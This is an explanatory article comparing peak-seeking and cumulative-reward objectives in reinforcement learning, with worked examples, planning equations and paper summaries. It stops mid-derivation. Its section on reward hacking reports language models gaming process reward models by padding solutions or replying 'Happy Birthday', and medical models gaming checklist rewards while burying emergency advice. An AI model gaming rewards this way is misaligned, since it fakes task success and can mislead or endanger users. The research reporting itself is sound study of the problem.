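# Peak-seeking and cumulative-reward objectives in sequential decision making

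## Two ways of scoring a sequence of rewards

Sequential decision making is the study of choices that come one after another, where each choice affects what the agent can do next. Economics, control engineering and computer science share a basic model in which an agent acts, its surroundings change, it receives a reward (a number for how good that step was), and it acts again. A finished episode produces a list of rewards, and anyone comparing two ways of acting has to turn each list into a single score.

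Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to act by trial and error, pursues the *cumulative objective*, which is to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The *peak objective* is to maximise the expected value of the single highest reward in the sequence. It suits a chemist who tries forty candidate molecules and takes only one to the laboratory, because the quality of the other thirty-nine does not matter.

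### The basic terms

Suppose a hiker stands in a car park where three trails begin. Each trail has three legs, and the hiker gives each leg a mark for its views. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the junction where the hiker is standing. An *action* is a choice the agent, here the hiker, can make in that state, such as taking the left-hand trail. The *reward* is the mark for the leg just walked, and a *reward function* gives the reward for each combination of state and action.

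A *policy* is a rule that specifies, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. "Go left at every junction" and "toss a coin at every junction" are both policies. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the start of an episode to its end.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend on the current state and action, but not on how the agent got there. This condition allows for chance, such as a path that floods on one day in ten. It fails if a knee gives out after two steep stretches in a row and the state does not record how steep the last stretches were. The standard fix is to add the missing history to the state.

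A *value function* gives the score an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows a given policy. This score depends on the objective. If a hiker has two legs left, each with a reward of 5, the hiker's current state is worth 10 under the sum and 5 under the peak. An *action-value function* gives the expected score if the agent takes a given action first and then follows the policy, so the agent can use it to compare the actions available in that state.

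A *planner* is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Two hikers can have the same reward function but different planners. They may agree on the mark for the view on every leg in the valley and still choose different trails, because one wants the highest total and the other wants the highest single mark.

### The two objectives as formulas

Write r₀ for the first reward, r₁ for the second, and so on up to r_T, the last. The cumulative objective is to choose the policy with the largest value of

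E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], or for short E[ Σ γ^t r_t ].

E is the expected value, the average over all chance events in the policy and the environment. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, which is fine for episodes that end. In a process that never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite as long as the rewards have a ceiling.

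The peak objective replaces the addition with a maximum:

E[ max(r₀, r₁, …, r_T) ].

The maximum-reward objective also has a discounted form, E[ max γ^t r_t ], in which a high reward counts for less the longer the agent takes to reach it. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) uses this form so that the agent prefers to get good rewards sooner. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) keeps the discount partly because its learning rule needs it to converge.

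The expected peak is calculated by finding the highest reward in each possible trajectory and then averaging those maximums. Averaging first can give a different answer. For example, suppose a trajectory has two steps, each of which gives a reward of 10 or 0 on an independent coin toss. At least one step gives 10 in three cases out of four, so the expected peak is 7.5. Averaging first gives 5 for each step, and the maximum of those averages is 5. The order doesn't matter for the sum, because adding the averages and averaging the sums both give 10.

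Sum and maximum are two of many ways to score a sequence of rewards. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, allow any function of the rewards as the score. One of their examples is the Sharpe ratio from finance, which divides the mean of a portfolio's gains by their standard deviation and so penalises volatile strategies. Nägele and colleagues treat maximising the sum as part of the definition of an MDP, so they use the term "non-cumulative Markov decision process" when the score is anything else. Other authors leave the goal out of the definition. The difference is only in terminology, but it explains why some papers describe peak-seeking as a problem inside an MDP and others as a departure from one.

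The two objectives coincide in some problems. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, note that researchers fit chess and Go into the standard framework by setting every reward before the end of the game to zero. If a win gives a reward of 1 and any other result gives 0, the undiscounted sum and the peak are equal in every game. When no reward is negative, the objectives can differ only if a trajectory contains more than one positive reward.

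### Three routes

The hiker's three trails are about the smallest case in which the two scoring methods rank the options differently. The rising route starts modestly and improves, the level route is decent throughout, and the spike route is dull except for one magnificent leg in the middle.

| Route | Rewards | First reward | Sum | Sum at γ = 0.5 | Peak | Worst reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
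| Rising | 3, 5, 5 | 3 | **13** | 6.75 | 5 | 3 |
| Level | 4, 4, 4 | **4** | 12 | **7** | 4 | **4** |
| Spike | 0, 9, 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | **9** | 0 |

The best score in each column is in bold. A hiker who maximises the sum takes the rising route, and one who maximises the peak takes the spike. A greedy hiker, who considers only the next reward, takes the level route because its first reward, 4, is the highest.

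Discounting makes the cumulative hiker choose more like the greedy one. The rising route is worth 3 + 5γ + 5γ² and the level route 4 + 4γ + 4γ². The rising route is worth more only when γ² + γ − 1 is positive, which requires γ to be larger than (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Below that value, the level route's higher first reward outweighs the rising route's higher later rewards. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, so the two hikers choose the same way.

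So someone who sees the hiker take the level route can't tell whether the planner is greedy or cumulative with a steep discount. No discount factor makes a cumulative hiker take the spike. Its discounted sum is 9γ, which would beat the level route only if 4γ² − 5γ + 4 were negative, and that expression is positive for every real γ. Without discounting, the reward on the spike's one good leg would have to exceed 13 for the spike to have the highest sum.

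When the peak is discounted, the spike is worth 9γ, the level route 4, and the rising route the larger of 3 and 5γ. A peak-seeker therefore chooses the spike if γ is above 4/9, or about 0.444, and the level route, which gives 4 immediately, if γ is below that.

The two objectives also respond differently to changes in the size of the rewards. Squaring every reward in the table changes the sums to 59, 48 and 81, so the cumulative hiker switches to the spike. The peak-seeker's choice stays the same, because squaring positive numbers never changes which one is largest. Veviurko and colleagues count this as a practical advantage for tasks where an agent has to reach a goal, since the designer only has to give better states larger rewards and need not work out what the rewards add up to along every path. The advantage shrinks when outcomes are uncertain, because an expected peak also depends on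 how much larger the rewards for better states are. A certain 6 has a higher expected peak than an even chance of 9 or 0 (6 against 4.5), but after squaring, the gamble's is higher (40.5 against 36).

Published examples have the same shape. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, draw three fixed paths through a small environment and find that the preferred path depends on whether one scores by sum, mean or maximum. (On the hiker's trails the mean adds nothing new, since all three have the same number of legs and the mean ranks them exactly as the sum does.)

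Gottipati and colleagues use a grid of 3 rows and 12 columns with gold mines in the top and bottom rows. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 moves. Each mine gives its reward once, and a move onto an empty or exhausted square gives a reward of -1. The mines in the bottom row are worth between 2.1 and 2.9 each, except the last, which is worth 6. This row gives a total reward of 27.5, the highest possible in the grid. The top row starts with mines worth 1 to 2.1 and ends with mines worth 7.2 and 9, for a total of 26.8. The two objectives therefore favour different rows, since choosing the top row over the bottom one lowers the total reward by 0.7 but raises the peak by 3.

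### The mirror case: the worst reward

Replace the maximum with a minimum and the agent tries to make its worst moment as good as possible:

E[ min(r₀, r₁, …, r_T) ].

When the lowest reward in a sequence determines its score, Nägele and colleagues call the task a weakest-link problem, and Cui and Yu call the objective a bottleneck objective. Both have network routing in mind. A connection whose links carry 100, 100 and 5 megabits per second delivers only 5, because the slowest link limits the whole connection. A connection with three links of 20 delivers 20. A router that added up the bandwidths would pick the first connection, 205 against 60, and get a quarter of the speed of the second.

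Safety is the other main use. *Planning with General Objective Functions*, by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected minimum is minus the probability of crashing at all, while the expected sum is minus the expected number of crashes. Suppose one way of driving leads to a single crash in 10% of trips, and another leads to three crashes in 5% of trips. The first has the higher expected sum (−0.10 against −0.15), but the second has the higher expected minimum (−0.05 against −0.10). Which objective is right depends on whether further crashes matter after the first, and it's not obvious that they don't.

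The level route's worst leg is better than the worst leg of any other trail. The greedy hiker also takes this route, but the two rules agree only because of the rewards in this example. If the level route ended with a 2, the greedy hiker would still choose it for its opening 4, while a hiker who wants to avoid a bad leg would switch to the rising route, where no leg falls below 3.

Maximising the smallest reward is an imperfect mirror image of maximising the largest. Flipping the sign of every reward turns "maximise the smallest reward" into "minimise the largest penalty", which is still a cautious aim. A peak-seeking agent tries to make the extreme value as extreme as possible, whereas a worst-reward agent tries to make it as mild as possible.

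### Where the peak objective came from

Veviurko and colleagues credit Quah and Quek with the first attempt, in 2006, at reinforcement learning for the maximum reward. The application was in finance, and Cui and Yu specifically mention financial derivatives. Quah and Quek wrongly swapped the expectation and the maximum in their derivation, and the idea attracted little further work for more than a decade.

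Scoring a sequence by its highest reward came back in 2020 through drug design. Gottipati and colleagues worked on programs that build a molecule through a series of chemical reactions, with a reward for the product of each reaction. Existing methods maximised either the total reward or the reward of the final product, so they could fail to aim for an excellent molecule that appeared partway through the series. Scoring by the peak avoids this problem. The same paper lists other searches in which only the best find counts, such as the search for a single formula that fits a set of data. In the same year, Wang and colleagues gave a planning method for a broad class of scores that includes the maximum, minimum and median, though it works only for environments without chance events.

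A separate line of work began in safety control, where engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis to work out from which states a controller can still reach a target or stay out of danger. The computations become unmanageable as the number of state variables grows, so engineers had reason to turn to reinforcement learning for approximate answers. But reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards, and it is hard to tell from a sum whether a robot ever hit a wall. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a discounted form of the worst-reward problem, which made it possible to apply learning methods to systems with unknown dynamics. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) developed the connection between reachability and learning in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*.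 Veviurko and colleagues point out that the 2019 paper's update rule closely resembles the one that appeared in drug design a year later.

In a recent example of this line of work, *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) use a reward that is positive only inside the goal region, so the highest reward along a trajectory is positive exactly when the agent reaches the goal. For hazards, they take the lowest value of a second quantity, which is positive only where the agent is safe. The score for a task such as "reach the target and never crash, before or after" is the smaller of these two numbers, so a positive score means the agent did both. They cite Wang, Cui and Yu, and Tang as related work on general objectives, so there is now at least some citation between two literatures that derived similar equations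 separately for years.

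## How the two objectives make an agent behave

Given the rewards, a short calculation shows how a perfect cumulative agent and a perfect peak-seeker would act. Real agents learn imperfectly, so it takes experiments to find out whether they behave like the perfect ones.

### Staying in a good place

Suppose the hiker reaches a viewpoint with a reward of 6 per step and has ten steps left. Staying for all ten gives a sum of 60, while leaving after one step for a car park with a reward of 0 gives a sum of 6. The peak is 6 either way, so the peak-seeker loses nothing by leaving and will do so for any chance, however small, of a reward above 6. For the cumulative hiker on a walk that never ends, with γ = 0.9, staying is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, so a single immediate reward followed by nothing would have to exceed 60 to be worth leaving for.

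Only some tasks require the agent to stay at the goal after reaching it. Veviurko and colleagues trained agents to steer a ball through a maze in 1,000-step episodes that continued after the ball reached the goal. They counted an episode as a success if the ball reached the goal at any time, even if it then rolled away, so the success rates don't show whether the trained agents kept the ball there.

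The same experiments suggest that indifference to staying can also help. In some versions, only every second, third or fourth cell on the way to the goal carried a reward. Both kinds of agent quickly learned to sit in a rewarded cell. As the rewarded cells got further apart, the cumulative agents tended to settle for a poor policy, while the peak-seeking agents still learned to reach the goal. Veviurko and colleagues give two possible reasons, which the experiment doesn't separate. Peak-seeking agents may need fewer examples of the rare moves that lead to a better cell, and they have no incentive to stay for a reward they have already received.

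### Losses on the way

Suppose one trail gives rewards of −100 and then 9, and another gives 8 and then 0. The first has the higher peak (9 versus 8), and the second has the higher sum (8 versus −91). A peak-seeker takes the first trail, while an agent that maximizes cumulative reward takes the second. The peak-seeker would still take the first if the −100 were −1,000,000. A loss matters to a peak-seeker only if it lowers the chance of a higher reward later, as a broken leg on the way up would.

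Gottipati and colleagues' gold-mining grid shows how complete this indifference is. Between the two rows of mines lies a row in which every square except the first gives a reward of −8. The mine with a reward of 9 is nine squares to the right of the start and two up, so an agent with 11 moves can reach it by 55 routes, always on its last move. Only one route, straight up the left-hand edge and then right, avoids the −8 squares, but all 55 have the same peak, with or without discounting.

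In all ten training runs, the peak-seeking agent ended up in the top row with a total reward of 26.8, which only the safe route can produce. The objective did not favor that route, so the preference presumably came from some detail of the learning process. Early in training, the peak-seeking agent's total rewards were lower than the cumulative agent's, which Gottipati and colleagues attribute to moves up through the −8 squares.

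Tang and colleagues trained agents on a smaller grid with a different penalty for each square, and their peak-seeker also ignored the penalties and favoured the shorter paths. They then trained agents on simulated robots, where ignoring losses did more harm. One of these robots, Hopper, has one leg and gets a bonus for each step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward movement, minus a penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode, so a cumulative agent loses all the later bonuses, while a peak-seeker loses only the chance of a single higher reward.

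The peak-seeking Hopper moved so aggressively that it lost its balance. Ant, a four-legged robot, ran too fast and rolled over. A simulated moon lander thrust hard and flew erratically, which made hard landings and crashes more likely. Tang and colleagues averaged their measurements over four training runs per objective, but they supported their descriptions of how the robots moved with only sample trajectories, so it's hard to say how often each accident happened.

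### Appetite for risk

Let m be the best so far, meaning the highest reward the agent has already received in this trajectory. Suppose the agent has one choice left, which will give an uncertain reward X. The final peak will be m if X turns out lower than m, and X otherwise. The choice is therefore worth

E[ max(m, X) ] = m + E[ max(X − m, 0) ].

Only outcomes above m add anything, and it makes no difference how far below m the rest fall. The second term has the same form as the expected payoff, in finance, of a call option with a strike price of m.

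Suppose an agent that has already received a reward of m can choose between a certain 6 and a coin flip that gives 10 or 0. The cumulative agent adds m to both options, so it always takes the certain 6 over the flip's expected 5. For a peak-seeker with m between 0 and 10, the flip is worth 5 + m/2, and the certain option is worth the larger of 6 and m.

| Best so far (m) | Value of the coin flip | Value of the certain 6 | Peak-seeker's choice |
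|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | Certain 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | Coin flip |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | Coin flip |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | Coin flip |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Either |

The peak-seeker switches to the coin once m exceeds 2. The advantage of flipping is greatest at m = 6, where the certain option can no longer improve on m, and disappears at m = 10, where neither option can. The agent has to know m to choose well, so a planner must keep track of it.

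A peak-seeker takes risks because it can fall back on m when an outcome is worse than m. With m = 4, a coin flip between 100 and −90 is worth 52 to it, although the flip's average is 5, the same as the original flip's. If m is lower than every possible outcome, the formula reduces to E[X], and the peak-seeker ranks the options in a last choice exactly as the cumulative agent does.

A fallback that is still to come can also make gambling worthwhile for a peak-seeking agent. Suppose the agent starts with nothing and will choose twice between a sure 6 and a coin flip that gives 10 or 0. Taking the 6 both times gives a peak of 6, and flipping both times gives an expected peak of 7.5. Doing one of each gives an expected peak of 8, because the agent gets 10 half the time and 6 otherwise. The cumulative agent takes the 6 twice, for a total of 12.

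All of this follows from the definition. Tang and colleagues' reckless robots fit the pattern, but they are weak evidence for it, because indifference to losses would cause the same falls even if the robots were not seeking risk.

### After the peak

Once the peak-seeking hiker has collected a reward of 9 and can't reach anything higher, sitting down, walking home and stepping off a ledge for −100 all have the same value, 9. A cumulative agent is indifferent only between futures with equal total reward, so the −100 would make it avoid the ledge.

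The peak-seeker's behaviour then depends on details its designers may not have considered. A program that resolves ties by taking the first action on its list will repeat that action until the episode ends. If the program has learned its values approximately, small errors in them will determine which action it takes. Any extra term in the objective, however small, will completely determine its behaviour. For example, some training methods include a bonus for acting unpredictably, and Veviurko and colleagues point out that this bonus helps a peak-seeker start moving again after it has visited a mediocre spot. This is useful in a maze, but the same bonus would keep a robot arm moving at random after it had finished its job.

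Discounting makes the ties start earlier. If the agent receives a 10 now and γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later has to exceed 27.3 to count for more. The agent has no incentive to pursue a 20 that is 69 or more steps away, even if it can reach it.

A designer can break ties in favour of the higher sum. This keeps the hiker off the ledge after the 9, but it doesn't prevent the earlier mistake, because the hiker still prefers a route through −100 to a 9 over a painless route to an 8.

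### Errors in the reward

So far the agent has had access to the true rewards. Usually it has only estimates, such as sensor readings or the output of another program. Suppose every state has a true reward of 5, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The largest of 10 such errors is about 1.54 on average, and the largest of 100 is about 2.51. A route through 10 states therefore appears to have a peak of 6.54 and a route through 100 states a peak of 7.51, though the true peak of each is 5. The average error stays near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.32 over 10 states and 0.10 over 100. The maximum picks out the largest error, and an average mostly cancels errors out. (Choosing the best of many answers from a language model runs into the same problem.)

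This selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose the 10 states on the short route are really worth 5.9 each. The short route's apparent peak then averages 7.44, still below the long route's 7.51, so a peak-seeker that trusts its estimates will tend to choose the long route even though it is worse. It will also favour places where the estimates are least reliable. If the standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the largest of 10 errors averages 4.6 instead of 1.5.

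If the sensor makes a new error at every reading, the peak-seeker has a reason to stay at one viewpoint. Taking a hundred readings there raises its recorded peak by 2.51 on average, although the view hasn't changed.

But reward errors that an agent can collect repeatedly are more dangerous under the sum. Suppose the reward function permanently overvalues one state by 2. Staying there for 100 steps inflates a cumulative agent's total by 200 but inflates a peak-seeker's maximum by at most 2.

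### Sums, minimums and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing the task better. Experiments with language models suggest that how designers combine rewards affects how soon it happens. Many of these experiments use a *process reward model*, a program that scores each step of a written solution, such as a line of algebra. Developers use its scores to train a second model to reason, and must decide how to turn the step scores into credit for the solution.

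Suppose a four-step solution has scores of 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.6, where the −0.5 marks a mistake. The sum is 1.6 and the minimum is −0.5. If the model adds three harmless opening remarks that score 0.8 each, the sum rises to 4.0 and the minimum stays at −0.5. The sum therefore rewards padding even though the mistake remains.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in training. In the usual sum-form, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later scores. In their minimum-form, the worst step and every step before it get the worst step's score as credit, and the steps after it get nothing. They approximate this rule by replacing each score rᵢ with

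rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T),

and then adding up as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At their setting of T = 0.1, the −0.5 in the example gets more than 99.9% of it.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, was trained on about 8,000 problems. With the sum-form, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before this training. The process reward model gave high scores to steps containing thinking about a problem and low scores to faulty attempts at solving it, so the sum-form pushed the model towards writing only the thinking. With the minimum-form, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 when training used only checked final answers.

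Cheng and colleagues also supplied correct answers for a tenth of the problems. The sum-form again collapsed at step 25, but the minimum-form's average rose to 53.3.

Training with the minimum-form objective and no reward for correct answers still failed eventually. At training step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the process reward model gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, which scores each step without seeing later ones, so its scores can't reflect that the solution never arrives. The minimum may also contribute. It tends to select a step that was scored too low, just as the maximum tends to select one that was scored too high. Each extra step therefore adds another chance of a bad score, and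 a model can avoid that risk by writing almost nothing.

Changing the rule for combining scores thus delayed the hacking from step 25 to step 270. The comparison doesn't include a maximum form. Its definition suggests that it would do poorly, because one high-scoring remark would give the whole solution a high score, regardless of the algebra.

Averaging step scores isn't a safe compromise either. In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the rest. The number of steps grew throughout training along with the reward. Extra steps don't raise an average by themselves, but easy ones dilute a bad score. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0 average 0.67, and adding three steps that each score 1 raises the average to 0.83.

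Similar failures occur when the reward adds up different qualities of one piece of work. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with three equally weighted qualities. An answer with only the first quality gets the same total as one with only the third, so training drifts towards whichever quality is easiest to achieve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes an agent whose reward was a weighted sum of five components. Around step 1,302, its accuracy started to fall while its scores for good behaviour kept rising.

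The weights in a sum also matter. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent received rewards for both its working process and its results. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the reward for results declined after update 30. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated this decline. Neither of the last two cases compares a sum with a minimum, so they support the diagnosis of what goes wrong with sums more than Cheng and colleagues' remedy.

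### Which objective suits a task

Four questions about a task help to decide between the sum and the peak.

| Question | Molecule search | Patient care | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does only the best item count? | Yes | No | No |
| Can anyone go back to it later? | Yes, from the program's records | No | No |
| Who bears the losses? | Whoever pays for the computing | The patient | Passengers and other road users |
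| How noisy is the score? | Very, if it is a prediction | Very | Crashes are clear, near misses less so |

Seeking the peak makes the most sense when failures do little harm and only the best result will be kept. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific discovery this way. Suppose the fastest known version of a program takes 2,000 microseconds. Getting it down to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, yet training for the average reward would give almost the same reward for both. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that most attempts may be terrible, because they keep only the best solution and don't need the model afterwards.

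Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy that people will run repeatedly. The argument for maximizing the sum of rewards is that every run affects someone. Each loss lowers the sum, a good state adds more to it the longer it lasts, and independent errors can cancel out.

A peak-seeking objective suits a search only if the agent can keep the best option it has found. Someone looking for a flat wants only one, but a flat they turn down on Monday may be gone by Friday. They should therefore judge the search by the flat they end up with, which may not be the best one they saw. The formula for risk treats the best option so far as a guaranteed fallback, so a flat-hunter who relied on it would take far too much risk.

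Molecule search passes the first three tests when it is done on a computer. If a laboratory robot carries out each reaction, a toxic or explosive intermediate product is a real loss that the peak objective doesn't count. The fourth test is a problem even on a computer. Gottipati and colleagues' peak-seeker found molecules that scored 0.08 to 0.15 points better against three HIV targets than those found by the cumulative version. Those scores are predictions of how active a molecule would be, so some of the gain could come from selecting molecules whose activity was overestimated. A new, independent measurement of the winning molecule would help, because the search didn't select for errors in that measurement.

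A score can also be accurate and still be the wrong thing to maximise. Another reward in the same study was clogP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. A common rule of thumb is that drugs taken by mouth should have a clogP of at most 5. The peak-seeking agent reached 27.60 and the cumulative-reward agent 27.22, so changing the objective did not fix the problem.

Patient care fails the first three tests for a peak-seeking objective. A treatment that gives one superb day and a month of misery scores well on its peak, even though the patient has to live through the month. A plain sum also has problems here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines language models trained to answer medical questions using a reward that adds up points from a checklist. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about whether someone needs an ambulance,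 and it is much easier to produce.

Training a small model on this sum raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. The researchers then grouped the checklist items so that a group earned its points only if the answer met every item in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. For yes-or-no items, requiring every item is the same as taking the minimum. This raised the checklist score to 35.0 and the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1. Another language model assigned both scores, and clinicians might have marked differently.

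Driving most clearly shows the problem with a peak-seeking objective. A car that drives through its destination at full speed earns the reward for arriving, and crashing in the next street doesn't lower its score. A cumulative-reward objective counts the crash, but enough small time savings can outweigh it.

Maximizing the minimum reward avoids that trade, but it can make an agent passive. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the lander trained this way descended more carefully, but Hopper saved effort by no longer using its joints and fell over, and Ant stayed close to the ground until it collapsed. A car trained this way would stay parked, so a usable driving objective has to include arriving as well as not crashing, as Sharpless and colleagues' score does.

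## Planning exactly for the best reward

Anyone who knows the rewards and the probabilities can calculate the best policy without training an agent at all. For the cumulative objective, the standard tool is the *Bellman equation*, which gives the value of an action from the next reward and the value of the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

Q is the action-value function of an agent that chooses optimally after its first action. The next state is s′, and the max runs over the actions a′ available there. *Backward induction* starts with the last decision, where there is no future to consider, then applies the equation one step earlier each time. It works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so one number per state is enough to summarise what might happen later.

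### The nested recursion

For the peak objective, the obvious change is to replace the plus sign with a maximum:

Q(s, a) = E[ max(r, γ max Q(s′, a′)) ].

This is the *nested recursion*, which Gottipati and colleagues call the max-Bellman formulation. On the hiker's spike route, with γ = 1, the last leg is worth 0, the middle leg max(9, 0) = 9, and the first leg max(0, 9) = 9, which is the correct value for the route.

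Because a process that never ends has no last decision to start from, the planner fills a table with a guess for every Q(s, a) and repeatedly applies the equation to the whole table. The table converges if the equation is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to any two tables shrinks the largest difference between their corresponding entries by at least a fixed factor.

The nested recursion is a contraction when γ is below 1. Multiplying two estimates of the future value by γ shrinks the gap between them, and taking the maximum of each with the same reward r cannot widen it. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls to at most 90 after one round, 81 after two, and below 1 after 44.

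So the nested recursion has exactly one solution, and repetition finds it. But that doesn't make the solution the expected peak. It is the expected peak if neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. (A policy that tosses a coin brings in chance even if the environment has none.)

When there is chance, the solution can be too low. Comparing r with the average of an uncertain future X never gives more than comparing r with each possible X and then averaging:

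max(r, E[X]) ≤ E[ max(r, X) ].

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Veviurko and colleagues apply it at every step to show that the nested recursion gives only a lower bound on the expected peak.

The bound is sometimes exact. In the earlier example of two independent coin tosses that each give 10 or 0, the second toss has an expected reward of 5. The recursion therefore gives the average of max(10, 5) and max(0, 5), which is 7.5, the true expected peak. The two sides of the inequality differ only when r lies strictly between possible values of X, meaning that the future could turn out either better or worse than what the agent already has.

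### A sure 6 and then a choice

Veviurko and colleagues give a small example in which the recursion picks the wrong option. In hiking terms, the first leg gives a certain reward of 6 and ends at a junction. From there, a ridge path gives 12 or 0 at even odds, depending on the fog, and a forest path gives 9 or 7 at even odds. Rewards are not discounted.

| Path | Second reward | Peak of the whole walk | Expected peak | Nested recursion |
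|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 12 or 0 | 12 or 6 | **9** | max(6, 6) = 6 |
| Forest | 9 or 7 | 9 or 7 | 8 | max(6, 8) = **8** |

The ridge is better because half the time it raises the peak from 6 to 12, and otherwise it leaves it at 6. The nested recursion ranks the forest higher because it averages the ridge's 12 and 0 to get 6 before comparing the result with the 6 from the first leg, so the ridge seems to add nothing.

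The recursion handles a chance event correctly if it resolves during the next step, but makes errors when it resolves further ahead. Suppose the ridge is the only path and the hiker learns during the first leg whether there will be fog. The recursion then treats "junction in fog" and "junction in sunshine" as separate next states. It takes the larger of 6 and 0 in fog and the larger of 6 and 12 in sunshine, then averages the results, which gives the correct value of 9.

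A hiker who starts at the junction with no reward should take the forest, which is worth 8, over the ridge, which is worth 6. A hiker who arrives with a reward of 6 should take the ridge. Both hikers are in the same state, so no formula that uses only the state can choose correctly for both. The right choice also depends on the reward already collected, which the state leaves out.

### Paying for improvements

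The missing fact is the best so far, m. Nägele and colleagues add it to the state and change the rewards so that an ordinary planner for sums finds the best policy for the peak:

1. Replace each state s with the pair (s, m), so that "junction with a best so far of 6" and "junction with a best so far of 0" are different states.
2. When a reward r arrives, pay the agent max(0, r − m) instead of r.
3. Update the best so far to max(m, r).
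4. Maximise the expected undiscounted sum of the payments.

The payments add up to the peak because each one equals the rise in the best so far. If r is above m, the best so far rises from m to r and the payment is r − m. Otherwise neither changes anything. Write m₀ for the starting value and m₁, m₂ and so on for the best so far after each reward. The total after n rewards is

(m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) = mₙ − m₀.

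The intermediate terms cancel, so the total equals the peak if no reward is negative and m₀ = 0. On the rising route, the rewards 3, 5 and 5 are replaced by 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the peak of 5.

When rewards can be negative, the first reward must count in full, and each later reward counts only by the amount it exceeds the best so far. The trail with rewards of −100 and 9 then scores −100 + 109 = 9. Without this adjustment, a walk with only negative rewards would score 0.

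Backward induction now solves the example. At the junction with m = 6, the ridge gives a reward of 6 or 0, an average of 3, and the forest gives 3 or 1, an average of 2, so the hiker takes the ridge. One step earlier, the first leg gives a reward of 6, so the expected total reward for the whole walk is 6 + 3 = 9, which matches the true expected peak.

The same calculation gives the right choice for any hiker who arrives at the junction:

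| Best so far on arrival | Average payment, ridge | Average payment, forest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | Forest |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | Ridge |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | Ridge |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | Either |

Ignoring m can lower the expected peak. Suppose the first leg gives 6 or 0 with equal probability. A hiker who always takes the ridge has an expected peak of 7.5, and one who always takes the forest has 8. A hiker who takes the ridge after a 6 and the forest after a 0 has an expected peak of 8.5, which is higher than any policy that depends only on the junction can achieve.

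The cancellation holds on every trajectory, so the new rewards add up to the peak on average for every policy, not only the best one. Nägele and colleagues prove this for any score that depends on the original rewards. Each new reward is the change in the score since the previous step, and the state must include whatever is needed to calculate that change. Existing guarantees for ordinary planning and learning methods then apply to the new problem unchanged.

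### Two ways to discount

With a discount factor below 1, there are two natural versions of the peak objective, and they can rank the same routes differently.

The first is the expected value of the largest γ^t r_t, which the definition of the peak objective already allowed for. Here the planner can't simply remember the highest reward, because a reward that arrives later has to be larger to count for as much. Veviurko and colleagues instead track a number y, which is the reward that would have to arrive now to match the best so far. It starts at 0 if no reward is negative. After each reward, the update is

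y′ = max(r, y)/γ.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 sets the bar at 10 for the next step and about 11.1 for the one after. Let V(s, y) be the expected value of the larger of y and the discounted peak from state s onward, under a given policy. If G′ is the discounted peak from the next state onward, then max(y, r, γG′) = γ max(y′, G′), and taking averages gives

V(s, y) = γ E[ max(y′, V(s′, y′)) ].

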